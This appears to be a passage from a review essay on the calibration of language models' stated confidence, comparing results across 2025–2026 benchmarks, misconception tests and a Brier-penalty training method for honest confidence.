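ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they have kept private. There are 50 questions of each kind: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The prompt asks for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, and explains that 25 means a random guess among the four options. Each model answered every question three times. One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per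 question.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
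| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

(The last column is the score for always stating one's own overall accuracy, $a(1-a)$.)

Two models scored slightly better than the volunteer, but the difference of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between a model's own runs, and one person is a weak benchmark. The models also got more questions right, which by itself improves (lowers) a Brier score. The volunteer's stated probabilities improved the score most over a constant forecast, by 0.103, compared with 0.079 for Opus 4.6 and 0.040 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

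Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Flash-Lite nearly always stated a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%. Its confidence had little relation to whether it was right, and it did much worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. Within each generation, larger models had better Brier scores. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point. Its Brier score fell from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard one, then rose slightly to 0.121 at the high one.

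On the unknowable questions, the strongest models tended to state 25% confidence even though they guessed right far more often than that. The answer options may have contained clues that the models used without raising their confidence. The prompt also gives 25 as the number for a guess, so the models may have stated 25% partly because they were following instructions.

Some newer models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely on images. In *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models whether each of 198 portraits was real or AI-generated. The average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was only 0.1 percentage points above its accuracy of 92.8%. Among the models they had tested a month earlier, the largest gap was 29 points, for Llama 4 Maverick.

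Sol's confidence may match its accuracy less closely than it appears to. The accuracy figure gives real and AI-generated portraits equal weight, although two thirds of the portraits were AI-generated. Without that weighting, Sol was right about 91% of the time, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy may be nearer 2 points. Even when average confidence equals average accuracy, a model can be overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. However, Sol was 8.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, a larger difference than for any of the earlier models.

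Kim and colleagues classified 3,738 of the models' written explanations and found that essentially none mentioned uncertainty or intuition. By contrast, 49.1% of the people in an earlier study with the same portraits said they had relied on a feeling. A user who reads only the explanation would miss any information in the model's confidence number.

Sol's confidence was much less well calibrated on questions about documents. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models from six companies 41 questions about a collection of synthetic financial documents, three times each. The models had to submit an answer, their confidence in it and a list of supporting files. When the folder held only the relevant documents, Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers and 98.5% on average, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated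 about 92% confidence on average and was right 89.4% of the time.

Grading errors may explain part of Sol's gap, because the grading program rejected some correct answers over their format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". But Sol's confidence would be accurate only if about 19 of its 21 answers marked wrong were actually right. A version of the program that accepted such variants changed the grades of only 46 of roughly 1,470 answers from all six models.

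When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, Sol stated a confidence below 90% for five answers, and only one of those was right. Low confidence was a useful sign of error but far too rare, since Sol also stated 90% or more for 22 wrong answers.

### Ranking that survives bad calibration

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The model then stated a probability for each and worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures, mostly because someone had already solved them or because their wording was flawed. They checked the successful proofs with Lean, software that verifies each step, though some proofs assume a few geometric facts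 without proving them.

For the remaining 87, the stated probabilities averaged 0.617 and implied about 54 solutions. The model found nine.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 (5%) |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 (5%) |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 (18%) |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 (38%) |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by always stating 0.5. But the model tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve, so the AUROC was 0.714. This tendency could have been useful to a mathematician, since the model solved four of the 17 problems (24%) for which it stated a probability of at least 0.75, compared with five of the other 70 (7%).

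Most of the error in the stated probabilities comes from their being too high. Replacing every probability below 0.70 with 0.05 and every other one with 0.23, the success rates in those two groups, lowers the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.086. Always stating the overall success rate of 0.103 would lower it to 0.093, so the ranking of the probabilities accounts for only 0.007 of the improvement. Even that small gain is overstated, because the correction is scored on the same outcomes used to calculate the success rates.

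The ranking result is also uncertain because it depends on only nine successes. A standard approximation gives the AUROC a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, which only just excludes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. The true margin is probably wider because some of the problems were related. One argument solved two of them, and another solved three.

### Why the results differ so much

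GPT-5.6 Sol appears in three of these studies, so its results show how much calibration depends on the task. Sánchez also gave it a short quiz on reading charts, which adds a fourth task:

| Task | Average stated confidence | Accuracy or success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 92.9% | 92.8% | +0.1 |
| Chart quiz | 97.9% | 97.1% | +0.8 |
| Financial documents | 98.5% | 82.9% | +15.6 |
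| Open conjectures (Sol Ultra) | 61.7% | 10.3% | +51.4 |

Sol stated about 98% confidence on both the chart quiz and the document questions, but its accuracy was 14 points lower on the documents. It looked calibrated on the quiz because the quiz was easy.

Michael and colleagues tested this pattern in a preregistered study of 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Across six sets of questions, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time, but they were overconfident mainly on the hard sets. Nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

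Sets of questions differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers designed LifeEval, a set in which they could vary difficulty alone. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age and guesses the age at which the person will die. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The researchers calculated the correct probability from US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average when the correct probability was 9.6%, and for 20 years they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

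A straight line through those two points rises by only 0.56 points of confidence for each point of accuracy, and confidence equals accuracy at about 66%. The models would be overconfident below that level and underconfident above it. Psychologists call this pattern the hard–easy effect, and it also occurs in people. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does. Models that reason before answering were less prone to the effect, with an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the others.

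Difficulty can't fully explain Sol's confidence, because Sol was more confident about the documents than about the portraits even though it did worse on the documents. An answer about the documents can combine real figures from real files in the wrong way, which may make an error look as well supported as a correct answer.

The choice of questions also matters. Sol Ultra kept only conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance, so a success rate of 10% guaranteed a gap of at least about 40 points between forecast and outcome. A well-calibrated forecaster would stay calibrated under this rule, because 60% of the problems it rated at 60% would still succeed. But if forecasts contain random errors, the highest ones are more likely to be too high. The researchers also couldn't see how the model would rate problems it considered hopeless. Including those would probably have improved its calibration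 and perhaps its ranking.

The wording of the prompt also affects the confidence a model states. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning shifted the stated confidence in the same answers by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. That shift is small compared with Sol's gap on the conjectures but large compared with the differences between the leading models in the *Confidence Bench* table.

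Asking for several possible answers has a larger effect. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 for its four best guesses with a probability for each, its ECE on science questions fell from 0.201 to 0.056. Listing alternatives may lead the model to give more weight to other plausible answers, much as people become less overconfident when they consider why they might be wrong. Asking ChatGPT to reason step by step before stating its confidence did not help. The 2026 studies also differ in when they asked for confidence. Sol Ultra gave its probabilities before attempting the conjectures, while models in the other tests stated their confidence along with an answer.

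Simply asking a small model for a percentage may yield no useful information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites results in which post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes an on-device model whose stated confidence averaged 98.8% on factual questions. Its ECE was 0.701, which implies that it was right less than a third of the time. Its AUROC was 0.471, so its stated confidence didn't rank right answers above wrong ones and, unlike Sol Ultra's forecasts, can't be corrected by lowering the numbers.

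### Stated confidence on misconceptions

None of the 2026 tests of frontier models was designed around popular errors. The clearest measurement of stated confidence on misconceptions is still the TruthfulQA result of Tian and colleagues from 2023, and a limited search found nothing comparable for newer models. For the five models they tested, the ECE of a single stated number was between 0.024 and 0.072 on TriviaQA, but between 0.345 and 0.440 on TruthfulQA. These are the results for GPT-4:

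| How the researchers obtained the confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, TruthfulQA | Selective accuracy, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.445 | 0.462 |
| Number stated with one answer | 0.024 | 0.350 | 0.622 |
| Number stated with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.198 | 0.619 |
| Phrase, converted using the survey | 0.051 | 0.241 | 0.651 |
| Phrase, converted using the model's own record | 0.056 | 0.082 | 0.632 |

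(Selective accuracy is the accuracy among the answers with the highest confidence, averaged over every possible cut-off. It depends on both accuracy and ranking, and higher is better.)

On TruthfulQA, the error was almost certainly overconfidence. If GPT-4 was right about 60% of the time, as its selective accuracy suggests, it could only have been underconfident by 35 points if its stated confidence averaged about 25%.

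A model that is well calibrated on ordinary trivia can be badly overconfident on misconceptions. Theory predicts this for a text predictor's probabilities. Confidence measured by agreement among sampled answers had the highest expected calibration error (ECE), which makes sense because a model can repeat a popular error every time. The confidence that the model stated as a number was somewhat better calibrated, so it probably reflects more than how often the model would give the same answer.

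The conversion in the last row of the table needs labelled examples. The researchers took a separate set of questions, recorded how often GPT-4 was right when it used each phrase, and substituted that figure for the phrase. This lowered the ECE from 0.241 to 0.082 but did not improve selective accuracy. It also works only if the user knows what kind of question is being asked. Suppose answers marked "almost certain" are right 95% of the time on trivia and 60% of the time on TruthfulQA (invented figures). Someone who reads "almost certain" after a single answer doesn't know which figure applies, because the main difficulty is recognising that the question tends to prompt a popular error.

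Some of the measured error may come from grading. GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 judged whether each reply matched a reference answer, which the researchers acknowledge is hard when a dataset gives only one correct answer. A true reply that differed from the reference might have been marked wrong, making a confident model look overconfident. The tested models are also old. Newer ones answer more TruthfulQA questions correctly, so they should make fewer confident errors, but their remaining errors may be just as confident.

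In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B also has a higher ECE on TruthfulQA (0.499) than on TriviaQA (0.113), but this probably has little to do with misconceptions. The model's error rate on TruthfulQA, averaged over different cut-offs, is only 0.005, so the graders must have marked nearly every answer as correct. The high ECE would then reflect underconfidence.

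Weak evidence suggests that stated confidence can detect errors that a model repeats. On the 100 TriviaQA questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other. Agreement with three further samples reached only 0.765 and 0.790, partly because some wrong answers got unanimous support. But the two models made only nine and eight errors, and nobody checked how many of those were popular misconceptions. In the same study, confidence differed only modestly between supported and contradicted claims in biographies the models wrote.

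### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages guessing, just as Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary test scoring does, and the reward ignores any confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence $q$, and receives

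$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is a penalty that is zero only when $q = p$, so the model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. With $p = 0.7$, the average is 0.49 for stating 0.7, 0.40 for stating 1.0, and 0.45 for stating 0.5.

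With honest confidence the expected reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. It can't gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0, because that earns nothing. If the penalty were log loss, an answer with a 10% chance of being right would earn −0.23 on average, even with honest confidence, and the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer and state 0. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it is bounded. Damani and colleagues report that other bounded penalties that favour honest confidence can be used similarly.

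The reward discourages the model from presenting a guess as a certainty without discouraging guessing itself, because even an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

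| | Base model | Ordinary reward | Ordinary reward plus separate classifier | Reward with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Other datasets: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other datasets: ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Other datasets: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

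(The classifier is a second language model that the researchers trained to predict whether an answer is right.)

The penalty almost eliminated calibration error on the training task with little loss of accuracy. On other tasks, it halved the base model's calibration error, while the ordinary reward increased it. An ECE of 0.21 is still large, and an AUROC of 0.68 means that the model often gave wrong answers more confidence than right ones. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the ECE was 0.26 with the ordinary reward and 0.10 with the penalty.

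The new confidence also ranked answers better than a linear probe on the ordinarily trained model's final layer, which had an AUROC of 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.53 elsewhere. The probability of the answer's tokens ranked answers slightly better than the new confidence on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its ECE was 0.36. Damani and colleagues attribute the high ECE to the problem Michael and colleagues describe, which is that the model has already chosen an answer in its reasoning.

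Another way to improve stated confidence is to correct it as the model writes. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* describes a method that reads the model's internal estimate of its accuracy from the hidden states, then shifts those states until the stated confidence matches the estimate. This substantially lowered calibration error in every model tested. However, the method can only be as good as the internal estimate, which may be wrong about an error the model learned from its training text.

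Whether training would help with misconceptions depends on the target for the model's stated confidence. If the target is agreement among its own samples, a model that always answers "Sydney" will learn to state 100%. The Brier penalty instead compares confidence with whether the answer is correct, so stating 95% for "Sydney" would score −0.90. But the model gets this penalty only if the training data include such questions. Training on ordinary trivia may teach a model to doubt itself only about obscure subjects, the same risk as with P(IK). Damani and colleagues did not test misconceptions. A test would need to train a model on some misconceptions and measure its confidence on others, with surprising truths mixed in.
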